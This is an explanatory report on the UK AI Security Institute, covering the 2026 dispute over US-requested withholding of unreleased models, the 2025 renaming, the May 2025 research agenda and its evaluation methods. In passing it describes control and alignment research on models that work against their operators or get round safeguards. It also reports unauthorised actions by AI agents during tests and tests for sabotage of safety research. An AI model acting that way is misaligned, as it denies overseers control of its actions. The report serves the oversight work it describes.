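On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British testers until the US government had reviewed them. Reuters' *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* identified Politico's sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior American official. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* attributed the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. The American official said the government wanted to secure US systems first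 and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg (*Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). In public, the British government said only that the Institute was still working closely with the US government and both companies.

The American official's claim seems to conflict with the Institute's access to Astra before its release at the start of September. American agencies may have finished reviewing Astra by then, or the policy may have been newer or looser than the official suggested. Press accounts also differed on the scope of the restriction. Politico described a request to two companies, while Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* described a block on all testing bodies outside the US. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new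 AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported a second refusal by Anthropic within a month, although Mint's account of the same story named only Mythos 5.1.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision after lobbying by Narayan. It said the Institute would again get unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* repeated the report.

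Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories and so covers only the public part of the dispute. The Institute had been without Mythos 5.1 since at least 1 September, 40 days before the Telegraph's report.

Narayan confirmed part of this at Imperial College London the next day, saying the Institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The government's announcement, relayed in WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), said this followed work with developers and the US government.

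The one model he named came from Google, which was neither of the companies in Politico's report. The Indian Express noted that he did not list every model under test and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. De Zoete made a public statement about Mythos 5.1, and Narayan said publicly that testing of new models was under way. Accounts of the White House request, its reversal and Narayan's lobbying come from press reports and unnamed officials. None of these sources shows whether the Institute ever received Mythos 5.1.

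Asked about access, Narayan said he was very confident that the Institute would be able to test the latest models. He also warned that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Should access be a legal right?

Calls for compulsory access began well before the dispute. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, published in May 2024, argued that the AI Safety Institute's approach was not providing proper assurance that AI systems were safe. It proposed replacing voluntary access with new statutory powers, and working with sector regulators to test AI in particular uses.

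Labour ministers seemed to agree for a time. Kyle said the government would work to make the companies' commitments mandatory, and the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* discussed a frontier AI bill the government was then drafting, but no such law followed.

Supporters of a legal right of access disagree about who should hold it. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to turn the Institute into an independent regulator with enforcement powers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants a separate regulator, with the Institute supplying technical evidence and ministers deciding which risks are acceptable.

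Companies may speak more freely to researchers who cannot punish them. Under the committee's arrangement, the Institute could keep that advantage while another body enforced the rules, though this would be harder if companies knew that everything they told the Institute would reach the regulator.

The committee's main argument is that relying on companies' goodwill is not enough, because they can withhold a model, keep an incident to themselves or release a model despite the Institute's concerns. Developers told the committee they would not release unsafe models. But they use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session to require meaningful access for independent evaluators and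 to let the regulator delay or prohibit a release.

The best evidence for the voluntary system Narayan defends is that the three leading developers were handing over models by July 2026 without any legal duty to do so.

Smith opposes compulsion more strongly. She argues that Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models, so new rules could slow the arrival of tools that British companies need to defend themselves. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The UK delays happened without any duty to submit models for testing, so the figures don't measure how much more delay such a duty would cause.

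The events of September 2026 showed that voluntary access can stop without warning, but a British law might not have restored it. If Politico was right, an instruction from the US government blocked access, and an American company given conflicting orders by the two governments would probably obey its own. Britain could threaten to keep a model off its market, but this would have had little effect on Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations. A rule covering the whole company would give Britain more leverage, because Anthropic has other products to sell there.

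On 10 November the Australian government announced a rule of that kind. Every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country would have to allow independent evaluation of its models, and a new regulator would enforce this. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement came without draft legislation, a starting date or thresholds for which companies it would cover.

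Some developers now accept part of the case for legislation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, included independent evaluators, testing and auditing in the principles for AI laws he published in November, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. A developer can support independent evaluators without accepting that a foreign government's testers should have a right of access to a model before release.

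### The position in late November 2026

In his October speech, Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that his announcement contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

A week later the government tabled its amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to the government, as reported in Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause would help it learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent others, with details to follow in secondary legislation. This is narrower than the sweeping power of inspection that Smith describes.

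*Cyber security*, an opinion piece by Miller, an executive in the industry, describes the clause as a power to gather information when an incident follows a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When MPs debated the bill in late November, Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would capture, and the minister replied that he might have to write to her. As the government and Miller read it, the power would be used after something had gone wrong, too late for testing before release.

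Burnham told the Liaison Committee on 30 November that independent checks on developers were one of his four aims for an international agreement. In the meantime, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the Institute's help in evaluating their models, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, though companies could decline that help.

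## The renaming of February 2025

Companies decide which models the Institute can test, but ministers and the Institute choose which risks to test for. They had published several lists of those risks before 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, changed the Institute's name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. Kyle promised that the work would stay the same, but critics thought he was cutting an important part of it. The earlier lists and the Institute's later publications support Kyle on most themes but contradict the government's account of bias.

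### The themes of 2023 and 2024

When the UK government launched the Institute in November 2023, it promised research on every risk from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. In the founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers divided the early tests into four areas:

- Dual-use capabilities: whether a model could help someone commit cyber crime, acquire weapons or run a disinformation campaign.
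- Societal impacts: psychological effects, loss of privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, systemic discrimination and harm to democracy.
- System safety and security: whether safeguards hold up when people try to break them.
- Loss of control: whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to human attempts to intervene.

DSIT expected the list to grow. It also wrote that both safety and security were in scope, 15 months before the AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute.

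In his progress report of February 2024, Hogarth kept the four areas, calling them misuse, societal impacts, safeguards and autonomous systems, but he narrowed two of them. Misuse now covered only chemical and biological capabilities and cyber attacks. Societal impacts became the more psychological theme that Summerfield took over, and Hogarth did not mention bias.

Four days later the Institute explained in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) that it had picked risks that were significant and plausible, and for which it had its own staff or a capable partner. It was still surveying other risks and planned to build the capacity to work on them.

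The same document contains the best evidence that bias had once been a real theme, because it describes two early Institute studies of it. In one, researchers repeated an earlier academic experiment on image generators, using the same prompts with a newer and wider range of models. They kept the first 12 images from each model. Image quality had improved, but the stereotypes remained. When asked for "a poor white person", some models still produced people with mostly non-white faces.

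The researchers designed the other study themselves. They invented profiles of teenagers with different interests, sexes and family backgrounds, and asked a language model, acting as the teenager's friend, to recommend a career. They chose careers because biased advice could affect a person's later earnings. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model suggested becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4%. When the parents were less affluent, it suggested diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%.

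The Institute planned to change direction somewhat. It wrote that it would build on the bias studies by testing how people really use AI, with a particular focus on its effects on their psychology and beliefs. By November 2024, when the Institute had evaluated 16 models, Ilott and Leung listed five subjects for its tests in *Our First Year*: cyber attacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, safeguards and impacts on society. They gave persuasion and manipulation as examples of their concerns and did not mention bias.

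### What Kyle announced

Kyle announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, and his department published a press release the same day. Ten days later he wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, and made a written statement to Parliament.

The additions were mostly about crime and defence. In the UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ministers announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. One of the team's first subjects would be the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The Institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence, and with the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the National Cyber Security Centre.

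In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle also told the Institute to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from any country. Earlier in the speech he had cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a sign of how sudden and unpredictable innovation can be. He said the government would share the test results with allies but could not discuss them in public.

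He also said that the Institute's scientists were not looking into freedom of speech and were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". In its press release, the government said more mildly that the Institute would "not focus" on either subject. In the still milder wording of the written statement on the UK Parliament website, the team's work did not "centre on" them, and the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". That wording would allow the Institute to study bias occasionally, which "not looking into" it would rule out.

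In his letter to Onwurah, Kyle (2025) said that other DSIT work would address bias instead. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems, and the department's work on AI assurance, which is meant to help organisations adopt AI responsibly. He did not say that either tests frontier models before release.

The press release did not mention loss of control, but it was prominent in Kyle's Munich speech. He said that the Institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems would be "catastrophic". In the letter and the written statement, he repeated a warning from the International AI Safety Report that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

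Three months earlier, Ilott and Leung had described a plan to give the Institute a legal basis as critical, but none of the four documents mentioned it. Kyle instead reassured companies that the Institute's testing was not a barrier to the market or a "blocker to innovation".

### The week of the announcement

In January 2025, the month before the renaming, the government accepted all the recommendations of Matt Clifford's growth plan, the AI Opportunities Action Plan, as Onwurah noted in the Commons debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). In Munich, Kyle linked the plan to the Institute by arguing that businesses would adopt AI only if they could trust it.

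Earlier in the week of the speech, world leaders and companies had met in Paris for the AI Action Summit, the successor to the Bletchley and Seoul meetings. US Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI, according to Axios, which reported the new name before Kyle announced it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* reports that the United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration on open, inclusive and ethical AI, which 60 countries endorsed.

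The American government objected to excessive regulation. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that the British government thought the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal with the harder questions about national security. The national security complaint is consistent with the British government's decision soon afterwards to put "security" in the name of its main AI body.

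On the day of the speech, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how its assistant, Claude, could improve public services and help scientists. The government's Sovereign AI unit negotiated the agreement, not the Institute. But ministers announced it in the same press release as the Institute's new name, and in that release Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would keep working with the Institute. The government therefore presented Anthropic as a partner for growth in the same document that described the body testing its models.

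### What people thought the new name meant

Kyle said in the press release that the Institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth that its focus had been on security from the start. Bhatti agreed in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, that the Institute had always concentrated on extreme risks such as biological weapons, and argued that the new name therefore achieved little. She wanted the government to turn the Institute into a centre for putting AI to use.

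British civil society groups mostly saw the renaming as a narrowing of the Institute's scope. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute gave the fullest criticism, which Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quoted at length. He welcomed fast action on crime but was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias out of the Institute's scope. He also asked who would study AI's wider effects on inequality, jobs and the environment. He pointed out that the International AI Safety Report treated harms from bias, discrimination and privacy violations as well established. Kyle had quoted the same report in Munich on loss of control.

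Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the London fact-checking charity Full Fact, was also critical, arguing that a government that stopped asking what data goes into AI models would leave those decisions to the largest internet platforms. A DSIT spokesperson responded in UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025) that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities for the Institute".

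The spokesperson's answer is wrong about 2023. Ministers named bias in the launch statement and again in the founding paper, and the Institute chose it as one of three case studies in the first account of its evaluations. The answer fits better from February 2024, by which time bias had disappeared from the Institute's lists. Freedom of speech, by contrast, had not appeared in any of the earlier lists.

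Some commentators thought the Institute had dropped loss of control as well. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, wrote for Fortune that it no longer appeared to be focusing on AI "running amok". The press release alone could easily have given that impression, but Kyle's speech, which came after the article, contradicted it. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*, from the Center for AI Policy, an American group, argued that a focus on misuse alone was too narrow, without relying on Meyer's mistake. It compared this focus to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether the plane is safe, and considered an institute's name unimportant as long as its work covered both.

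Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, was more concerned about military use of AI. She had led Trail of Bits' work for the Taskforce in 2023 and so knew the Institute's early evaluations first-hand. Khlaaf (2025) thought the partnership with the defence laboratory showed the government turning to frontier AI for defence and national security, where models can have exploitable weaknesses and leak sensitive training data. She welcomed signs that the Institute might study these risks but warned that superficial checks could lead to unsafe systems being declared safe. She said evaluators should be insulated from industry partnerships.

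Kyle described the defence partnership more narrowly. He wrote in his letter that the laboratory would help assess the "dual-use scientific capabilities" of advanced AI, which means finding out whether models could help someone make weapons. This work continues the misuse theme of 2023 and does not involve approving models for the armed forces. Khlaaf's warning about industry is harder to answer because of the Anthropic agreement.

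Meyer also suggested that the British government was falling into line with Donald Trump's administration, and nine months later Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) similarly described a shift away from AI safety to align with new American priorities. The evidence is mainly that the renaming came a few days after Vance's speech and the joint refusal in Paris. Kyle's remark about freedom of speech also makes more sense as a message to Washington than as a description of the Institute, which had no work on freedom of speech to drop. But Britain did not copy the American name, as the US institute dropped the word "safety" only four months later. Axios also reported that in 2024, under Joe Biden, a congressional committee had passed a bipartisan bill to create a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability".

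*AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an OECD analyst's entry in the organisation's database of AI policies, reaches the opposite conclusion from the critics. It describes the new name as reflecting a "broader mandate" covering both safety and security, but the founding paper had already included both in the Institute's mandate.

### The themes before and after

After the renaming, AISI listed six risks it was working on. The table lists them beside the earlier themes. The safeguards entry comes from the separate list of research areas on AISI's website.

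| November 2023 | February 2024 | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities | Misuse (chemical, biological and cyber) | Cyber misuse; dual-use science; criminal misuse |
| Societal impacts | Societal impacts | Societal resilience; human influence |
| Loss of control | Autonomous systems | Autonomous systems |
| System safety and security | Safeguards | Safeguards |

Every theme from February 2024 has at least one successor. The societal theme became two, one about how widespread AI affects the economy and society and the other about how AI could manipulate people. Criminal misuse is the clearest addition, although the founding paper had mentioned cyber crime. In July 2025, five months after Kyle launched the criminal misuse team, AISI was still advertising for someone to lead it.

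The Institute's stated purpose hardly changed either. In 2024 Ilott and Leung described it as giving governments an empirical understanding of the safety of advanced AI. In July 2025 the minister Clark told Parliament that the Institute existed to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*).

The Institute's blog is a better guide to the work it finished than these lists, which show what it intended to do and can include a team that has lost its staff. AISI published 97 posts there between February 2024 and 26 October 2026. The next table groups them by main subject, based on their titles and summaries.

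| Main subject | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 26 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse: cyber, biology, crime | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| Safeguards and model security | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Loss of control, including alignment | 1 | 7 | 11 |
| People and society | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Safety cases | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Evaluation methods and tools | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| News, partnerships and work on several subjects | 12 | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 23 | 33 | 41 |

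Work on society continued after the renaming. It accounted for two of the 25 posts (8%) before 14 February 2025 and eight of the 72 (11%) after it. The later posts cover political persuasion, chatbots' answers to voters, flattery by AI models and AI's effect on productivity at work. They also cover the award of 20 grants in April 2025 from a programme the Institute had opened the previous October. Meyer had cited the programme as evidence of the old remit, because it invited proposals on bias in transport and emergency services.

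No post from the three years mentions bias in its title or summary. The 2023 studies were part of a longer post, and the Institute published no follow-up mainly about bias in the year before Kyle's speech. Birtwistle was right that the government had explicitly excluded a subject it once promised to cover. Judging by its publications, though, the Institute had stopped working on bias well before the announcement.

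Posts about loss of control rose from one in 2024 to seven in 2025 and 11 in 2026, the reverse of what Meyer expected. Several of the most recent followed unauthorised actions by AI agents during the Institute's tests.

The increase in posts about misuse probably owes more to the abilities of newer AI models than to the renaming. The only two misuse posts in 2025 dealt with crime, the subject Kyle had added. The first post of 2026 about cyber attacks came a year or more after his speech, and eight of that year's 11 misuse posts are about cyber. By then the Institute was testing much stronger models, including Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The zero for 2024 is misleading, because the Institute reported its cyber and biological tests that year in three general posts, which are counted in the bottom row.

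The count has several weaknesses. The year given for 27 posts comes from their position in the list, which runs from newest to oldest. Some posts could go in more than one row, such as an October 2026 study of data filtering as a safeguard for biological models, which the table counts as misuse. The Institute's own labels overlap too. For example, AISI filed its July 2025 post on crime under societal resilience. It also put at least 17 of the 23 posts from 2024 under "Organisation", including the joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its labels can't replace a count by subject.

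The number of posts is also a poor measure of effort, because a short notice about a partnership counts as much as an experiment that took a year. Reclassifying two or three posts would considerably change the rows with few posts. The blog also over-represents work the Institute can discuss openly. Ilott and Leung wrote that it could not publish all its results because they often contained sensitive material, and Kyle's plan to share results only with allies could hide more. Research for the defence laboratory is among the least likely to appear on the blog, so the count can't show whether the Institute was turning towards defence, as Khlaaf believed.

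## The research agenda of May 2025

On 6 May 2025, less than three months after Kyle renamed it, the AI Security Institute published *Our Research Agenda*, a much fuller account of its plans than any minister had given. The Institute called the agenda a snapshot of its current priorities and hoped it would attract staff and funding and persuade other researchers to work on the same problems.

The agenda has eleven strands. Six deal with particular kinds of harm, two with ways of measuring what models can do, and three with solutions. The last column of the table compares each strand with the Institute's earlier publications.

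| Strand | Problem the Institute set out | New in 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| **Risks** | | |
| Cyber misuse | Models are getting better at tasks that could make cyber attacks more frequent and more sophisticated | No, in the 2023 founding paper |
| Dual-use science | Models that are very good at science could help people do harm (the agenda goes no further) | No, in the 2023 founding paper |
| Criminal misuse | AI could help criminals more than the internet already does, but it is uncertain which crimes will grow | Yes, Kyle announced the team in February 2025 |
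| Autonomous systems | Models may become able to cause catastrophic harm on their own | No, a named theme by February 2024 |
| Societal resilience | Widespread use of AI could disrupt institutions, and it is unclear how fast people will adopt it | Yes, according to the Institute |
| Human influence | As people hand decisions to AI, it may gain the power to manipulate them | No, a first study came out in September 2024 |
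| **Measurement** | | |
| Science of evaluations | Researchers lack agreed methods, mature tools and careful statistics | No, similar work came out in September 2024 |
| Capabilities post-training | Testers underestimate models unless they work to bring out their best performance | Partly, a bounty for related tools opened in November 2024 |
| **Solutions** | | |
| Safeguard analysis | Attackers will increasingly misuse AI systems or disrupt them | No, in the 2023 founding paper |
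| Control | Nobody can guarantee that a model's goals match human intentions, so developers need restrictions that work even if they don't | Probably, the team first appears in March 2025 |
| Alignment | Nobody has a reliable way to stop very capable systems from getting round safeguards and causing harm | Partly, related work on safety cases began in 2024 |

Societal resilience is the only strand that the Institute labelled new, although societal impacts had been a theme since 2023. The new part was a plan to track how businesses, organisations and individuals use AI.

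### How the Institute chooses risks

The Institute listed three main factors in its choice of subjects:

- The risk could cause severe and widespread harm, or threaten national security.
- The most advanced AI makes the risk considerably worse.
- A government-backed research body is best placed to deliver the solutions.

The test the Institute described in February 2024 was partly about what it had the staff or partners to manage. The 2025 factors also include whether the work belongs in government.

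Cyber misuse easily meets all three conditions. The Institute was worried about attacks on critical national infrastructure, which would threaten national security, and about criminals carrying out profitable attacks on a larger scale. More advanced models worsen the problem because they can do more of an attacker's work. Cyber misuse meets the third condition because the Institute can work with the National Cyber Security Centre, which knows about real attacks that a university would not hear of. AISI had made a similar argument in October 2024, when it wrote that state-backed evaluators had a unique ability to bring national security information into their tests.

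Bias is the most disputed omission from the agenda. The Institute does not appear to have published an assessment of it against the three factors.

Whether bias meets the first factor depends on whether the Institute meant "or" or "and". Biased career advice of the kind the Institute had once tested for could do widespread harm if millions of people relied on it, but it would not threaten national security. In its list of factors, the Institute referred to severe and widespread harm "or" threats to national security, which leaves room for bias. A few paragraphs later, when introducing the six risk domains, it joined the two with "and", which rules bias out.

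Bias meets the second factor less well. The Institute's earlier comparison of image generators suggested that progress had neither eliminated stereotyping nor clearly worsened it. Much simpler software can also discriminate, for example if a company trains it on past hiring decisions.

The third factor is less decisive. Kyle had assigned bias to other programmes in his department, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces discrimination law. But the Institute has better access to unreleased models than those programmes or the Commission.

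A strict reading of the factors therefore excludes bias, mainly because of the second one. But the Institute did not apply the factors strictly elsewhere. Its societal resilience strand covers changes in the labour market and people's overreliance on AI, neither of which is an obvious threat to national security. The Institute justified that strand by pointing to sectors that greatly affect people's lives, especially where people encounter AI they cannot control or consent to. Bias in hiring or public services would fit that description well. Kyle's statement in February that the Institute would not work on bias probably explains the topic's absence better than the factors do.

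The Institute also wrote that government priorities would inform its future research topics. It described AI-generated images of child sexual abuse as an emerging area it was exploring, though the government had already assigned the subject to the criminal misuse team. The Institute published its approach to the problem that December.

### Three routes to influence

The Institute cannot order anyone to do anything, so it has to persuade people who can act. Its agenda lists three ways of doing so.

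It called the first "state awareness", meaning keeping officials informed so that they can make better policy. The main audiences were the rest of the British government, the American government and national security partners, followed by other governments and the international network of institutes. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, published in December 2025 with the Institute's first public survey of its results, describes the Institute's findings as part of day-to-day contact with companies, security partners and foreign counterparts. The directors' letter to Burnham in November 2026 used the same route to reach the top of government. This route can work quickly, but it depends on what officials do with the information.

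Under "international protocols", the Institute planned to turn its findings into best practices and standards, and then win support for them from developers, companies that use AI and other governments. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help, so the Institute has more potential partners than it had in 2023. The latest attempt, the Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), followed Burnham's promise at the United Nations in September 2026 to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems. In it, staff offered to help establish practices that could later inform formal technical standards, but said the Institute was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers", so such standards would work only if companies chose to adopt them.

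The third route is to be an "independent technical partner to labs". The Institute tests a company's models, reports dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, and shares ways to fix them. For example, it had attacked early versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifier filters. This is the most direct of the three routes because a developer can change a model before releasing it, but it is also the easiest to cut off, as the dispute over Mythos 5.1 showed.

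The words "independent" and "partner" are in some tension. The Institute advises companies on their safeguards and also judges whether those safeguards work, and it did not explain in the agenda how it would keep the two jobs separate. Its science of evaluations team is meant to be an independent voice on the quality of measurements, including the Institute's own, but the team works inside the Institute.

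None of the three routes includes regulators or the public, although techUK's (2025) summary of the agenda lists both among those with whom the Institute would share findings. The Institute does publish a good deal, and charities and researchers use its free testing software. But the agenda has no plan for getting test results to a regulator that could act on them, a gap the Ada Lovelace Institute criticised a year later.

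### What the Institute withheld

The Institute wrote that it could not publish the full scope of its methods and objectives because the work was sensitive. It gave the dual-use science strand only one sentence in the list of risks and a note that the document would not cover the details. For the other ten strands, it published some methods and what it called a sample of its future research topics.

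Secrecy about biology and chemistry is justified because a detailed test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen would also show an attacker which steps are hardest and which questions are worth asking. Publishing alignment research is less dangerous, and the Institute wanted as many outsiders as possible to help with it. The day after the agenda came out, the Institute's alignment team posted a longer version of its own plans, *UK AISI’s Alignment Team*, which explained how it would divide the subject into well-defined problems for researchers in existing fields.

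The Institute's job advert *Expression of Interest- Chem Bio* describes some of the missing strand. The work covers how a model's abilities carry over from one scientific field to another, where safeguards fail, and which routes to harm are realistic. Successful candidates would also turn their findings into recommendations for companies and government. The advert shows that the team exists and roughly what it does, but not which dangers it considers most urgent or what it has found.

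The published test results are also incomplete. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, the Institute had published detailed evaluations of two models, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when it had tested 22 models without naming them. The Trends Report of December 2025 covered more than 30 models but aggregated their results to show general trends, as techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) explains. Readers could see that models in general were improving, but not how a particular company's model had done.

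The Institute became more open in 2026, when it published results for Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra. All four publications dealt with cyber attacks. Judging by the titles and summaries on its blog, it has not published chemical or biological test results for any named frontier model since the agenda came out.

All this makes it hard for outsiders to judge the Institute's priorities. The agenda gives no budget, staff numbers or deadlines for any strand, so readers can't tell whether alignment receives as much money as cyber misuse or a tenth as much. The Institute also didn't publish a list of the risks it had considered and rejected, which would be the best way to check whether it followed its own factors. When it publishes nothing on a subject, outsiders can't tell whether it has stopped the work or is keeping it secret. The blog is a reasonable guide to what continued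 in most strands, but for dual-use science, job adverts and lists of senior staff are often better evidence than publications.

### From measuring risks to reducing them

In its first year the Institute mostly tried to find out what models could do. DSIT had also expected it to build technical tools, but the examples in the founding paper, such as secure methods for fine-tuning, were meant to help governments and regulators.

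*Safety cases at AISI*, a post the AI Security Institute published in August 2024, explains the reason for going further. At that time a developer could argue that a model was safe from certain severe risks simply because tests showed it was too weak to cause them. A future model might be strong enough, and its developer would then need other evidence, for example that its safeguards would hold or that the model would not try to do harm. Somebody would have to develop those safeguards and ways of testing them.

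The AI Security Institute announced the change of emphasis on 11 March 2025 in *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*. It wrote that capabilities were advancing faster than the measures meant to contain them and that the gap was "growing fast", but gave no figures. It said it had built evaluations over the previous year and promised to do and fund more research on reducing the risks.

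The post assigned this work to three teams, each meant to deal with a problem the others could not solve:

1. Safeguard analysis deals with people who misuse AI. Its measures include training models to refuse and monitoring conversations.
2. Control deals with a model that is itself working against its operators, which ordinary safeguards are not designed to resist. Its measures include having other AI systems watch the model and asking people to check suspicious actions.
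3. Alignment deals with models too capable for those checks, because at some point human auditors can no longer follow what the model is doing. The aim is then a model that does not try to cause harm in the first place.

The Institute was recruiting for all three teams. It had also just set up a Challenge Fund, with grants of up to £200,000 for academics and non-profits.

Two months later the same three teams became the solutions part of the agenda. The Institute wrote that it gave priority "not only" to assessing risk but to mitigating it, so it was adding to its testing rather than replacing it. Eight of the eleven strands still came under research on risks, although some of them included work on solutions. The criminal misuse team, for example, planned to show developers which criminal requests their models failed to refuse. The Challenge Fund, which paid for work on solutions, also supported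 research on testing methods, according to techUK.

Stronger evidence of a real change came later, when the Institute and its partners committed £27 million to external alignment research. By October 2026, the Institute listed "advancing solutions like safeguards, alignment, and control" on its home page as one of its three kinds of technical research.

### Changes since May 2025

The Institute wrote in the agenda that its list of risks might change, but it does not seem to have published a second edition. In November 2026 its blog index, *Updates on AISI's work*, still listed only the version of 6 May 2025, and its web page footers still linked to the agenda.

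The Institute had barely changed the agenda's text by August 2026. A copy from that month still described societal resilience as "a new research activity for 2025" and called the Institute's software agent "currently" the best on a test of cyber skills. One passage was probably out of date when it was published. In it, the Institute promised to publish details shortly of a benchmark for models that copy themselves, but it had announced RepliBench, apparently the same benchmark, a few weeks earlier.

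The teams have changed much more than the agenda itself. The blog now has a "Model Transparency" label, which first appears on a May 2026 report about whether AI systems will become harder to oversee. No strand of the agenda has that name, although the autonomous systems team had planned to study models whose reasoning people cannot read. The label "Chem-Bio" has replaced dual-use science. "Red Team" now covers posts on safeguards, including some from before the agenda, and tests of whether models would sabotage safety research. In the agenda, the autonomous systems team was responsible for finding out what models tend to do.

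The Institute most recently set out what it considers urgent in its October 2026 post on best practice. It argued that rapid progress had outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and that risks were now emerging earlier, while companies were still developing their models. The control strand of the 2025 agenda already covered part of this, since it focused on AI systems working inside the companies that build them. The post did not replace the agenda, and the Institute has not publicly explained how its newer teams fit into the eleven strands.

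## How the Institute measures what a model can do

Each of the Institute's routes to influence depends on measuring reliably what models can do. In October 2024 AISI called model evaluation "a new and rapidly evolving science". By 2026 its researchers had shown that some of its earlier tests understated what models could do.

### One test from start to finish

The Institute's methods range from sets of several hundred questions to studies in which people work with a model. The stages are clearest in a test of hacking skill, because success is easy to define.

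Testers start with a way a model could help cause harm, such as breaking into a company's network, and list the skills this would take, including finding and exploiting flaws in code and writing malicious software. They then write tasks that need those skills. Many are "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which testers hide a short piece of text, the flag, in a computer system, and the model can reach it only by exploiting a weakness.

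The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI's December 2025 survey of its results, grades cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. The easiest require technical skills but little knowledge of security. Apprentice tasks require one to three years working in security, practitioner tasks three to ten, and expert tasks at least ten. Testers need this range because a task that two models both complete, or both fail, doesn't show which is stronger.

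Testers then try to get the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. A language model by itself only produces text, so testers connect it to a scaffold, software that lets it run commands, use other programs and work through a problem in steps. AISI spent two weeks improving the tools, instructions and structure of one leading model's scaffold, and the model's success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The model also needed only about 13% as many tokens as before, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, to solve a quarter of the tasks. AISI tuned the scaffold on a separate set of tasks, which reduces the risk that the gain came from fitting the scaffold to the test.

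A model can solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers normally repeat each task ten times. A program can check whether a model found the right flag, but open answers need a judge. For written laboratory instructions, AISI uses two other language models, which mark each answer on a ten-point scale. A score below five means the instructions lack something essential. AISI then checked a selection of the instructions in a real laboratory. It has also published a statistical method that uses the marks of such automatic judges while estimating how reliable the judges are.

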